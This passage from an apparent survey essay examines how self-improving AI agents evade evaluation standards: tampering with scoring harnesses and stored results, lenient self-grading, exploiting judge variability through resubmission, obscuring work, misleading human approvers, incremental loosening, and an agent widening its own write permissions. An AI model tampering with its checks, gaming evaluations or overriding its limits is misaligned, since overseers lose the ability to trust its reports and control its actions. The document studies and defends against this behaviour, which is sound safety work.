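| Completeness | Every required item is present when the system judges work or hands it on | Partly: required tests, but not required runs or records |

The rule doesn't fully cover any of these categories. Wang and colleagues' main example, the edit that overwrites the recorded accuracy with 1.0, is entirely outside it. They classify the edit under recording and representational fidelity because the stored number no longer matches the result. Suppose the ratified standard requires 90% accuracy and a variant achieves 62%. After the edit, the selection step reads 1.0 and keeps the variant. The standard still requires 90%, so a maintainer who compared the old and new standards would find no difference.

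Keeping the code that scores and records results out of the agent's reach is more practical than extending the rule to cover this tampering. The extended rule would define the pass set as whatever the whole system would accept, instead of what the written standard would accept, so overwriting the accuracy would count as a loosening. But the comparison would then have to cover the entire harness, and the limits on comparing arbitrary code described earlier would apply. Since most of what these agents do is edit the harness, nearly every improvement would go to a human for ratification.

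### How common harness tampering is

To measure how well an auditor can detect tampering, Wang and colleagues needed examples labeled as tampering or harmless. Real harness changes have no such labels, and short invented ones would be unrealistically easy, since real tampering can be hard to spot among many harmless edits. So they took recorded changes from three self-improving systems and had GPT 5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. One edit in each pair broke an obligation, while the other was harmless but had the same location and apparent purpose.

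They tested eight prompted language models and two models trained for the job. In one task, the auditor had to classify an edit that the researchers pointed out (1,765 samples). In the other, it had to find the tampering itself (1,801 samples). These were the strongest auditors:

| Auditor | Correctly classified | Planted tampering found | Harmless planted edits wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
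| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% |

The auditors were much worse at explaining what was wrong. None named the correct role or the correct obligation for more than about 61% of the planted edits.

The researchers then used Luna to audit the published runs of five systems. Luna found less of the planted tampering than Sol, but a full run of the second task cost about $8, compared with $244 for Sol. Four of the systems improve themselves: the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM); ADAS and AFlow, which search for better agent designs and workflows; and HyperAgents, which can also revise its own improvement procedure. The fifth, ScientistOne, is an automated research system that edits its workspace but does not evolve its harness.

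| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | A prominent role among the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Execution (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | Evaluation (59%) |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | Recording (30%) |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | Execution (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | Evaluation (38%) |

The error rates matter a great deal for the lower figures. Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless planted edits, but a single iteration can contain many edits, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among k harmless edits is

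> 1 − 0.937ᵏ.

With three harmless edits per iteration, false alarms alone would flag about 18% of iterations, so AFlow's result is compatible with no tampering. False alarms alone could produce the three highest rates only if each iteration contained about 15 to 29 harmless edits that were as easy to mistake for tampering as the planted ones. They seem unlikely to be the full explanation, particularly for ADAS, where 29 such edits would produce about 1.8 findings per iteration instead of 1.12. But real changes often span many edits, so false alarms probably inflate these rates somewhat.

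Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which lowers the estimates. Natural tampering may be easier or harder to recognise than planted tampering. The audit is good evidence that harness tampering is common in at least some systems, but differences of a few points between systems mean little.

The rates also do not measure how often an agent tried to cheat. Wang and colleagues define tampering by observable differences between the old and new harness, regardless of intent or whether the edit helped the variant. An accidental bug that drops failed runs from the results would count as tampering.

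The breakdown of findings by role suggests how much the ratification rule would miss. In ADAS, 42% of the findings concern execution, which the rule doesn't cover. The rule might catch more in HyperAgents, where 59% of the findings concern evaluation, but it would cover only those that loosened the criteria, and the audit doesn't count these separately. The audit also sorts findings by obligation, and 48% of AFlow's concern provenance, which the rule doesn't cover either.

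Tampering also persisted. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run and counted the tampering findings it had inherited. These agents carried an average of 5.2 findings in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM, compared with 1.0 in ScientistOne and 0.3 in AFlow. In HyperAgents and DGM, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100 iterations. These runs were also the longest, so tampering had more time to build up.

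An agent can pass a fault to later versions without involving its evaluation standard. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which misleading benchmark tasks led HyperAgents to add a standing instruction to skip a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after evolving further on a clean benchmark.

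### Lenient grading under a fixed standard

An evaluator can also apply a standard too generously without anyone changing the standard or the harness. Unlike tampering, this leaves no edit for someone to find. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. Such errors can accumulate in a long-running loop.

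Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested this with an agent that edited a website to increase signups. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The agent couldn't reach the simulator. Each run had six cycles, and in each cycle the agent proposed a change that a gate accepted or rejected. There were three gates, with three runs each:

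- The first accepted a change if the agent had edited the site and reported an improvement.
- In the second, a stronger model read the files, the edit and its own past verdicts, with instructions to reject by default.
- The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose.

The agent reported an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, signups stayed the same or fell.

| Gate | Accepted changes that did not help | Highest signups reached | Final signups |
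|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

All the runs started at about 33 signups, and the agent found the obvious improvements early. In one run under the first gate, it raised signups to 104 in three cycles by removing unnecessary steps and rewriting the landing page. It then added customer quotes and other features usually considered good practice. Signups fell to 91, while the loop logged six improvements in a row.

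The stronger model was more critical, but it also rejected 37.5% of the real improvements, because the files didn't show how users would respond. On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as having an email field. The same model accepted no unhelpful changes on this task. The agent's own report was a poor guide even here, since half of the changes accepted based on it brought no gain.

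With only three runs per gate, the differences in final signups are uncertain. Park and Choi also changed their main measure after registering a draft plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and the gates accepted none of those, because every accepted change that failed to help did harm. The new measure also counts harmful changes, which seems more sensible.

The ratification rule would prevent the agent from weakening the standard "accept a change if it increases signups", so its wording would stay the same in all these runs. But the standard constrains the agent very little if the agent's own report is the measure of whether signups rose.

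Grading by an outside measurement prevents the agent from grading itself leniently, but the measurement can still be flawed. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator showed more signups, although the model judge flagged that the new accounts would be unverified.

### A new model that reads the same words differently

A project can also change its pass set by accident when it replaces the model that applies the standard. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models on a fixed collection of 348 machine-learning research proposals, using the same instructions. Newer versions were not consistently stricter:

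- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially constructed set of proposals, but the difference was smaller and uncertain on the wider collection.
- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the wider collection the same score. The proposals in its top 30% changed by 59% compared with version 3.1.

The Mistral result would be easy to miss because the new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal and, when asked only to list defects, found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. The failure was in turning that assessment into a score. As with the rubric that Wahi's optimiser emptied, such a change would make a project's standard far looser or far stricter, depending on the pass mark.

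Giving the old and new versions the same background facts barely reduced the differences, so the differences don't seem to come from one version knowing more. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essay marking. Severity shifted in all five version comparisons, with no consistent direction even within one company's models.

The rule could cover replacing the evaluator model if the standard specified the exact model version, prompt and settings. Replacing the model would then change the standard, and it would need ratification because nobody can prove that the new model accepts only what the old one would. The agent could still add the new model as a second reviewer without ratification, provided that a patch had to satisfy both models.

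*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out that a model fixed to one version can still reach different verdicts when it runs again. An agent that may resubmit rejected work can exploit this without tampering. If a bad patch has a 10% chance of passing each time, and the runs are independent, it has about a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. A project can limit resubmissions or keep the first verdict for an unchanged patch.

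When both the agent and the evaluator have changed, a higher acceptance rate is ambiguous. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping old versions of the system and rescoring them with different versions of the evaluator. For the coding project, the result might look like this:

| | Old reviewer | New reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent's patches | 60% accepted | 72% accepted |
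| New agent's patches | 63% accepted | 75% accepted |

The project's reports would show a rise from 60% to 75%. Only three points would come from better patches, and the other twelve from a more lenient reviewer.

Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new model before use with about 200 judgements on a fixed set of examples. The project first looks for a collapse like Mistral's, and should not use the model if it finds one. It then checks whether the order of the examples has changed by more than it would between two runs of the same version. If it has, the project would need to rescore past work. If only the general level of the scores has moved, adjusting the scale is enough. This check would give a human who has to ratify a new evaluator much better evidence than the model's release notes.

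### Gaming and work that is hard to assess

Gaming leaves both the standard and the evaluator alone. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a formal account of why it is hard to eliminate. They assume that quality has N separate dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K, and that the agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among them. Let wᵢ be the true importance of dimension i and rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it. The agent behaves as if the importance of dimension i were

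> λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the aims the evaluation is meant to serve. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

Suppose the coding project tests whether patches are correct but not whether they are secure, and both matter equally. Let both true weights be 1, the evaluation's weights be 1 for correctness and 0 for security, and λ be 0.5. The agent then acts as if correctness had a weight of 1 and security a weight of 0.5. If correctness and security each grow with the square root of the effort spent on them, the agent puts 80% of its effort into correctness and 20% into security, when an even split would be best.

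Wang and Huang use the term *Goodhart regime*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, for cases where the evaluation stays fixed and the agent shifts its effort towards whatever the evaluation covers. The ratification rule doesn't prevent this. It lets the agent add a security test without human ratification, but an agent driven by its acceptance rate has no reason to do so.

Coverage also gets harder to maintain as agents gain tools, because tools can interact. With T tools, Wang and Huang assume at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the share of tool pairs whose interactions matter. If α is one half, 10 tools give at least 32.5 dimensions and 40 tools give at least 430. A project that writes three checks per tool, each covering a different dimension, would cover at most 92% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 28% with 40.

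These results depend on the model's assumptions. The dimensions may be correlated, for example, so that careful work on correctness also improves security. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this would weaken the effect, though only a perfect correlation would remove it.

In the *Campbell regime*, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, the agent also makes the evaluation less effective through the work it submits, without editing the evaluator. For example, a coding agent might submit a sprawling patch that no reviewer can follow when a short one would do. The reviewer's instructions are unchanged, but the reviewer now accepts faults that would have been obvious in a simpler patch.

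Wang and Huang conjecture that agents move into this regime once their capability passes some threshold. Extra effort on the work brings diminishing returns, so at some point obscuring the work may gain the agent more than improving it. Just beyond the threshold, a more capable agent could leave its users worse off. Wang and Huang give only a partial argument for this and say they have not proved it.

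Some evidence supports a milder assumption behind the conjecture, that better agents produce work that is harder to evaluate even when they aren't trying to. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) finds that evaluators agree less about the outputs of stronger models, with a correlation of −0.51 between quality and agreement across 32 models. The drop is modest, from an average agreement of 0.81 for base models to 0.76 for models that reason before answering. More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean more error, and none of this shows an agent deliberately obscuring its work.

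A stricter standard can help here too, for example by limiting the size of a patch or requiring a separate explanation for each part. The maintainers can include both requirements in the ratified standard from the start instead of waiting for the agent to propose them.

### What a partial safeguard is worth

The usual argument for keeping the ratification rule despite its many gaps is defence in depth, the practice of stacking several imperfect protections so that one can fail without causing a disaster. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that if each of several techniques would be enough alone, and their failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail together is very small. For three techniques that each fail 10% of the time, that chance is 0.1%.

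That argument doesn't transfer easily to the ratification rule, because the rule and the other protections block different kinds of tampering instead of backing each other up. An agent that can't loosen the standard without ratification can edit the stored results instead.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) shows how much depends on whether the agent looks for another way to cheat. The agents worked on three machine-learning tasks and could edit the files in their workspace. The researchers studied two ways to cheat: changing the code that computes the score and using the test data during training. They tried a protection against each, then both protections together.

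A scripted attacker that tried both methods succeeded in every episode with no protection or only one, and failed in every episode with both. Ordinary agents, which were told to improve the score but not told to cheat, tampered with the scoring code in half of the episodes and never touched the test data. For them, protecting only the score reduced successful cheating from 50% to zero.

The two models in this experiment, TinyLlama and a version of Qwen, were weak compared with current models, and a more capable agent might well switch methods. So the rule probably helps most against agents that loosen their standards carelessly or because it is the easiest option. It may do little on its own against an agent that searches for ways to raise its score.

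A better argument for the rule is that an intact standard makes other tampering easier to detect. In the variant with a real accuracy of 62% and a recorded accuracy of 100%, the project would see the discrepancy immediately if it kept the ratified tests and reran them outside the agent's harness. If the agent had been free to rewrite the tests, the second run could also have returned 100%. Atinafu and Cohen rely on the same principle when they compare the score that the agent's workspace reports with one from an untouched copy of the scoring code.

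This argument works only if the project has an independent evaluator, because a fixed standard is of limited use when the only evidence about the work comes from the agent. The agent must not be able to edit the evaluator's code, its inputs or the records of its results, and it should not have access to the hidden test data. When success depends on something outside the files, as it did with website signups, the evaluator also needs its own way to measure it.

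In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, protecting the scoring code increased the median running time by about 25% to 31% for ordinary agents, but the full set of protections added only about 2% when the agent made no edits. To limit the slowdown, a project could run the independent evaluation only on variants it is about to keep, which are usually far fewer than those it tries.

When the project finds tampering, restoring the changed file may not be enough. *Layered Mutability* (2026) points out that the agent may have formed memories under the tampered file, and these can continue to shape its behaviour after the file is restored. Later variants may also have inherited the change. The project therefore needs records of which variants descend from which, so that it can return to a version from before the tampering and re-evaluate every later variant.

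Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will be enough in the long run, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They prefer to design agents with no reason to tamper. That would be a more complete solution, but until developers can build such agents reliably, a protected standard and an independent evaluator make some tampering harder and some of the rest visible.

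## What human ratification must do for the rule to work

Even with a protected standard and an independent evaluator, the ratification rule requires a person to decide whether to accept work that the project used to reject. A program can count the patches that a reviewer minimum of 6 would admit, but the count doesn't show whether the project should accept them. That depends on the project's purpose, and the maintainers, who answer to its users, have the authority to decide it. They may also know things that aren't recorded in any file, such as that unclear code caused last year's worst outage. Unlike the agent, they normally gain nothing when its acceptance rate rises.

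The maintainers' authority means little if they can't refuse a change. Their outside knowledge helps only if they see the change and understand its effect, and they lose their independence if the agent steers their decision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives similar conditions for oversight in general. The overseer must be able to make a difference, know enough about the situation, control their own actions (including their attention), and want to reduce the risk. A maintainer whose bonus depends on the number of accepted patches would fail the last condition.

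Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Ratification becomes a pseudo-option if the change takes effect after three days without an answer. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* allows automatic approval after a time limit only for low-risk changes, and sends other unanswered requests to a backup approver. It puts changes to guardrails in the highest risk tier, and looser evaluation standards seem to belong there too. Overseers may also engage less when they have no real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

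The agent must also be unable to tamper with the approval process. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* recommends keeping final approval outside anything the system under revision can modify. The recommendation is an inference from known cases of tampering, and the survey says its effectiveness still needs testing.

### What a request should contain

Suppose the coding agent wants to lower the reviewer minimum from 7 to 6. A prompt that asks only "Allow this change to the review settings?" would leave the maintainer guessing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys approval prompts, counts diffs (line-by-line comparisons of the old and new text) among the most informative. But a diff that replaces a 7 with a 6 doesn't show which patches will now get in. A usable request could look like this:

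| Part | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Exact edit | Reviewer minimum: 7 → 6. No other changes. | Pipeline |
| Effect on stored cases | 14 of 200 stored patches move from fail to pass, with a link to each. Maintainers had rejected three of them by hand. | Pipeline |
| Total change since the reference version | Reviewer minimum: 7 → 6. No tests removed. | Pipeline |
| Reason | "Reviewers mark patches down for the style of automatically generated files." | Agent |
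| Expiry | The minimum returns to 7 after 30 days unless a maintainer renews the change. | Agent, subject to the maintainer's approval |

The maintainer can check the reason against the stored cases. If only five of the 14 patches contain generated files, the edit is broader than the problem, and the maintainer can refuse it and ask for an exemption for those files. The expiry date limits the damage from a loosening that everyone forgets. Returning to 7 is a tightening, so it needs no further approval, although patches accepted in the meantime stay accepted.

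Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests to send emails, share documents and make purchases. Each person saw 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, through one of four interfaces:

| Information shown | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
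|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best interface, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

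People may also stop looking once a result looks fine. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers work with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. When the faulty code passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks, even though they had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

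Participants were more alert straight after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults at that point, compared with one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the result is some reason to put the most doubtful cases at the top of every request. In the example, those are the three patches that maintainers had rejected by hand.

### A trading agent that revised its own rules

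*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when review moves from before a change to after it. AllPath is a personal trading agent that trades shares with simulated money at live market prices. It has a written strategy for each investment, with a thesis and a set of trading rules. Each night it reviews the day and may propose revisions.

Code checks every proposed revision before it takes effect. It confirms, for example, that the strategy file hasn't changed since the agent read it, and that the agent isn't giving itself more authority to trade. It doesn't check whether the revision is a good idea.

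For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each revision that came out of the nightly review. He approved four of the six revisions and rejected two, taking a median of 8.8 hours per decision. Both rejected proposals had passed the code checks, and both would have bought more shares near the current price after a rise. The operator refused because he thought that semiconductor stocks moved in cycles and that the price would come back down. That belief appeared nowhere in the proposals, so it is an example of the outside judgement a human can add. It may not have been correct, and Zhang doesn't report the account's returns.

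For the next five weeks, revisions from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. All 56 passed, and each took effect within about two minutes. The revisions showed no consistent direction. Four moved a stop, the price at which the agent sells to limit a loss, closer to the market price, and five moved one further away. The revisions also added 19 rules. The operator later removed 11 of these, after a median of 8 days (range 1 to 17). Four of the 11 were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies on the same night.

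Zhang cautions that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, since the operator may have restructured the strategy for other reasons. Adding a rule doesn't necessarily tighten the standard, because a new rule can tell the agent to buy more. The evidence comes from one operator, who is the paper's first author, and the market changed between the two periods.

Still, the lag shows why a human has to ratify a change before it takes effect. The operator continued to review the agent's rules, but about a week late. If a project that receives 100 patches a month reviewed a loosened standard after eight days, it would already have judged about 27 patches by that standard. Waiting 8.8 hours for approval seems minor in comparison, because work can continue under the old standard.

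All four of AllPath's live strategies were once in draft status for days, so nothing was monitoring their stops, yet every page showed them to the operator as normal. The operator found this by checking manually, and the interface now labels such strategies "not monitored".

Before another feature went live, an independent reviewer found that approving an old request could undo a stricter stop that had since taken effect. Whenever the operator opens a proposal, AllPath now compares it with the current file and blocks it if the file has changed. A coding project needs the same protection, or a maintainer who approves one loosening could unknowingly reverse a later tightening as well.

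### Approval under load

Most approval prompts concern single actions, such as running a command, and people see many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts are harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command.

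Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier as the new default, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake, so maintainers may do better. But the gap is large, and other evidence points the same way:

- In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.
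- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had turned on automatic approval.
- *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.

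It may well be right to leave spotting dangerous commands to the classifier, and a project can screen ratification requests automatically before a person sees them, as AWS recommends. But a classifier has no authority to decide whether the project should accept less readable code, because that is a question about the project's goals.

People may also take ratification requests more seriously than prompts to approve commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents for approval. Some of those users may just have changed their minds, but the rejections show that people don't approve everything by reflex. A request to loosen a standard is more like a plan than a command, provided such requests stay rare.

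If requests to loosen the standard become routine, reviewing them may stop being worthwhile. In the earlier example, a reviewer had to catch at least one in ten bad loosenings for review to be worthwhile, and Anthropic's testers fell below that rate after 50 prompts.

Tightenings can use up the same attention. Suppose the coding agent lowers its notification threshold, as Soni's runtime did, and the maintainer's weekly alerts rise from 10 to 60. Nobody has to approve the change, because it lets nothing new pass, but the maintainer may then skim the next request for a loosening. An agent could do this on purpose. The project could prevent it by limiting how many alerts the agent may add before a human has to agree, and by sending ratification requests through a separate channel.

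A project can also monitor its reviewers. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that records how long reviewers take, how often they reject a change and whether they open the evidence. If approvals take seconds, nobody opens the evidence and a quarter passes without a rejection, the system stops admitting changes unattended. The equivalent for the ratification rule would be to pause all loosening until someone has reviewed the recent approvals. These measures need interpretation, because an agent that makes only sensible requests would also get few rejections. Occasionally inserting a request that a careful reviewer should refuse, as in Anthropic's test, would give clearer evidence.

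Approvers may not improve with practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills that oversight requires. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, stronger Python programmers were better at fixing hidden faults, but people with more experience of AI agents were not. So a project should probably choose approvers who still work on its code.

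### When the agent makes the case

The agent benefits from approval and usually writes the request, so it may present a loosening more favourably than it deserves, even without intending to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied models trained with a standard method that rewards answers people like. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. Evaluators, who had only a few minutes per answer, accepted incorrect answers more often than before the training, by 24.1% on a reading test and 18.3% on a programming test.

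Asking the agent to explain itself can make the human reviewer too quick to approve its requests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. They accepted more of the AI's answers as correct when they saw its reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. A good record can have a similar effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) finds that earlier helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. An agent that has made 20 sensible requests might therefore face less scrutiny on the 21st.

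*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions of their code changes generally match the edits. But it measures the similarity between the description and the edit as a whole, so a description could score well while leaving out the two lines that matter. The paper suggests automatically flagging descriptions that match poorly, which would help more with careless requests than with carefully misleading ones.

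The safest approach is to let the agent write only the reason. In the request above, a pipeline that the agent can't modify produces the diff, replays the stored patches and calculates the total change. The maintainer reads those parts before the agent's reason. The agent shouldn't choose which stored patches to replay, since it could pick ones that make the loosening look harmless.

The agent also shouldn't be able to keep asking for a looser standard until someone agrees, just as it shouldn't be able to keep resubmitting a rejected patch until it passes. Each request should therefore list earlier refusals of the same or a similar change, including refusals by other maintainers.

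### Many small loosenings

A maintainer can read every request carefully and still approve a series of changes that they would have refused as a whole. Suppose reviewers can give fractional scores, and the agent asks ten times to lower the minimum by 0.2. The project has 200 stored patches, of which 80 pass at the start, and each request admits four more:

| Request | Reviewer minimum | Newly pass with this request | Newly pass since the start |
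|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 → 6.8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6.8 → 6.6 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.2 → 6.0 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 5.2 → 5.0 | 4 | 40 |

After the tenth approval, the minimum has fallen from 7 to 5, and 120 patches pass instead of 80. The agent has followed the ratification rule, because a human approved every step. Comparing each request with the last ratified standard doesn't reveal the total change, since that standard drops with each approval. Each request should therefore show the total change from a fixed reference version. The tenth request would read "7.0 → 5.0, 40 more patches pass".

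Medical regulators face the same problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a manufacturer that keeps updating a diagnostic program. An update could be up to 5 percentage points worse on sensitivity (the share of ill patients the program detects) if it was better on specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), or the reverse.

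In one simulation, each update made the program 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so ten would lower both by 6.25 points, more than the rules allowed in a single step. The program became steadily worse when the simulated regulator compared each update only with the version in use. Requiring each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version limited the decline.

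Comparing updates only with the original version also worked badly. In a simulation where the program first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better, that policy did about as poorly as approving everything, because later versions could lose earlier gains. The same could happen in the coding project. If the maintainers raise the minimum from 7 to 8 and the agent later asks to lower it back to 7 in small steps, a comparison with the original would show no loosening. After a deliberate improvement, the maintainers should add the new standard as a second reference and have each request show the change from both.

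The totals are comparable only if the pipeline replays the same stored patches each time. But an old collection gradually stops resembling current work, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that protection against gradual decline can fail when the data change. A project could keep the original patches for the running total and also replay a recent sample.

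Showing the total helps only if the maintainer reacts to it, so the project could also require a second maintainer's approval once the total passes a set limit. With a limit of 5% of the stored patches, the third request in the example would need that approval because it would bring the total to 12 of 200 patches, or 6%.

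## Other rules for who may change the standard

People approve many requests they should refuse, so a project might prefer a rule that relies less on their approval. Some rules forbid the agent to tighten or loosen its standard. Others let it loosen the standard without asking anyone, as long as the change passes a check or stays within a limit people set earlier.

### Freezing the standard

The simplest alternative is to prevent the agent from changing the standard at all. Soni does this in the later release, which lets the system improve its own ability at tasks as well as tighten its policy. Soni argues that this calls for a stronger judge, because models are very good at appearing to improve when they haven't.

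An acceptance gate decides which changes the system keeps, under five conditions:

- The gate adopts a change only if it brings a verified gain and survives simulated attacks. A tie is not enough.
- The improver can't edit the acceptance criteria at all.
- The system can undo any adopted change in one step.
- The gate adopts nothing on the strength of old tests alone, since the system could have learned to fit them.
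- Only externally verified answers count, not the model's confidence in them.

In a simplified model of the gate, Soni checked all 72 possible inputs and found that the conditions always held. The checker also caught five deliberately broken gates, one for each condition. In a run with a small language model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. It adopted no candidates on tasks a model could already do. These are again Soni's own tests, and the rise in accuracy comes from a single run.

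Freezing the standard stops an agent from tightening it to favour a successor or block unwelcome work, and nobody has to work out whether an edit loosens it. A project can enforce the freeze without locking any files, as Atinafu and Cohen did by computing scores from an untouched copy of the scoring code. The copy is useful even when nobody cheats. In 11 of 240 unprotected runs in which the agent changed nothing, the reported score differed from the reference score.

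The drawback is that someone outside the loop has to do all the maintenance. Under Soni's condition about old tests, that person must keep supplying new ones. A fixed standard also becomes less useful as candidates improve. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), a search under a fixed evaluation eventually stopped finding better coding agents, while a search with a changing evaluation kept improving.

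### Refusing the agent's edits to its own limits

A freeze is harder to arrange when the agent needs to edit the file that contains its limits. Dispach, a program for running agents, gives each agent a tool for changing its own configuration. In one case, a user asked an agent to create a file, but the agent had no permission to write in the user's home directory. It added that directory to its list of permitted locations and then wrote the file.

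Hossain and Mahmud (2026), in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*, tested a check that prevents this. The agent may change settings that give it abilities, such as its tools and schedules. The check protects six settings that limit it:

- where it can write files
- who can message it
- which network address it listens on
- which variable holds its access token
- which commands it must not run
- whether it can write after reading untrusted content

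Hossain and Mahmud's tool in effect freezes the first five settings. It rejects every new value, even a stricter one, because it can't always distinguish a narrower value from a wider one. Swapping one permitted directory for another, for example, restricts the agent in one place and frees it in another. The last setting has one value that plainly switches the protection off, so the tool applies a directional rule and rejects only that value.

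They gave models 18 requests, all of which allowed the agent to change its settings. Six asked for an outcome that the agent could most easily reach by changing a protected setting, such as making the agent available to a laptop on the same wifi. Six named the forbidden change, and six asked for legitimate changes. GPT 5.6 Luna saved forbidden changes at these rates:

| Protection | User asked for an outcome | User named the change |
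|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Instructions naming the six settings | 10 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Instructions describing the forbidden effects | 0 of 36 | 19 of 36 |
| Both sets of instructions | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Check in the configuration tool | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Without protection, the model saved a forbidden change on 25 of 72 requests. Each written prohibition worked only on requests that used its vocabulary, and the model still saved some forbidden changes when given both. Across all the runs with the check, this model and a small Llama model attempted a forbidden change in 65 of 167 cases and saved none.

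The number of attempts matters because a safeguard also has zero failures when no model tries to get past it. Another evaluation of Dispach used six hostile web pages, and the model saved no harmful changes. But it hadn't attempted any, so the result doesn't show whether the safeguard works.

The models were doing what users had literally asked for in the most direct way. A coding agent could similarly weaken a test because a user wants a patch merged today. So a standard needs protection even from an agent that has no stake in its own score.

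The guarantee covers only changes made through the configuration tool. An agent with a shell, which lets it run system commands, can rewrite the file directly. The check doesn't stop the agent from enabling a shell, and most coding agents need one. A coding project would therefore have to protect its standard some other way, such as by keeping it on a server the agent can't write to.

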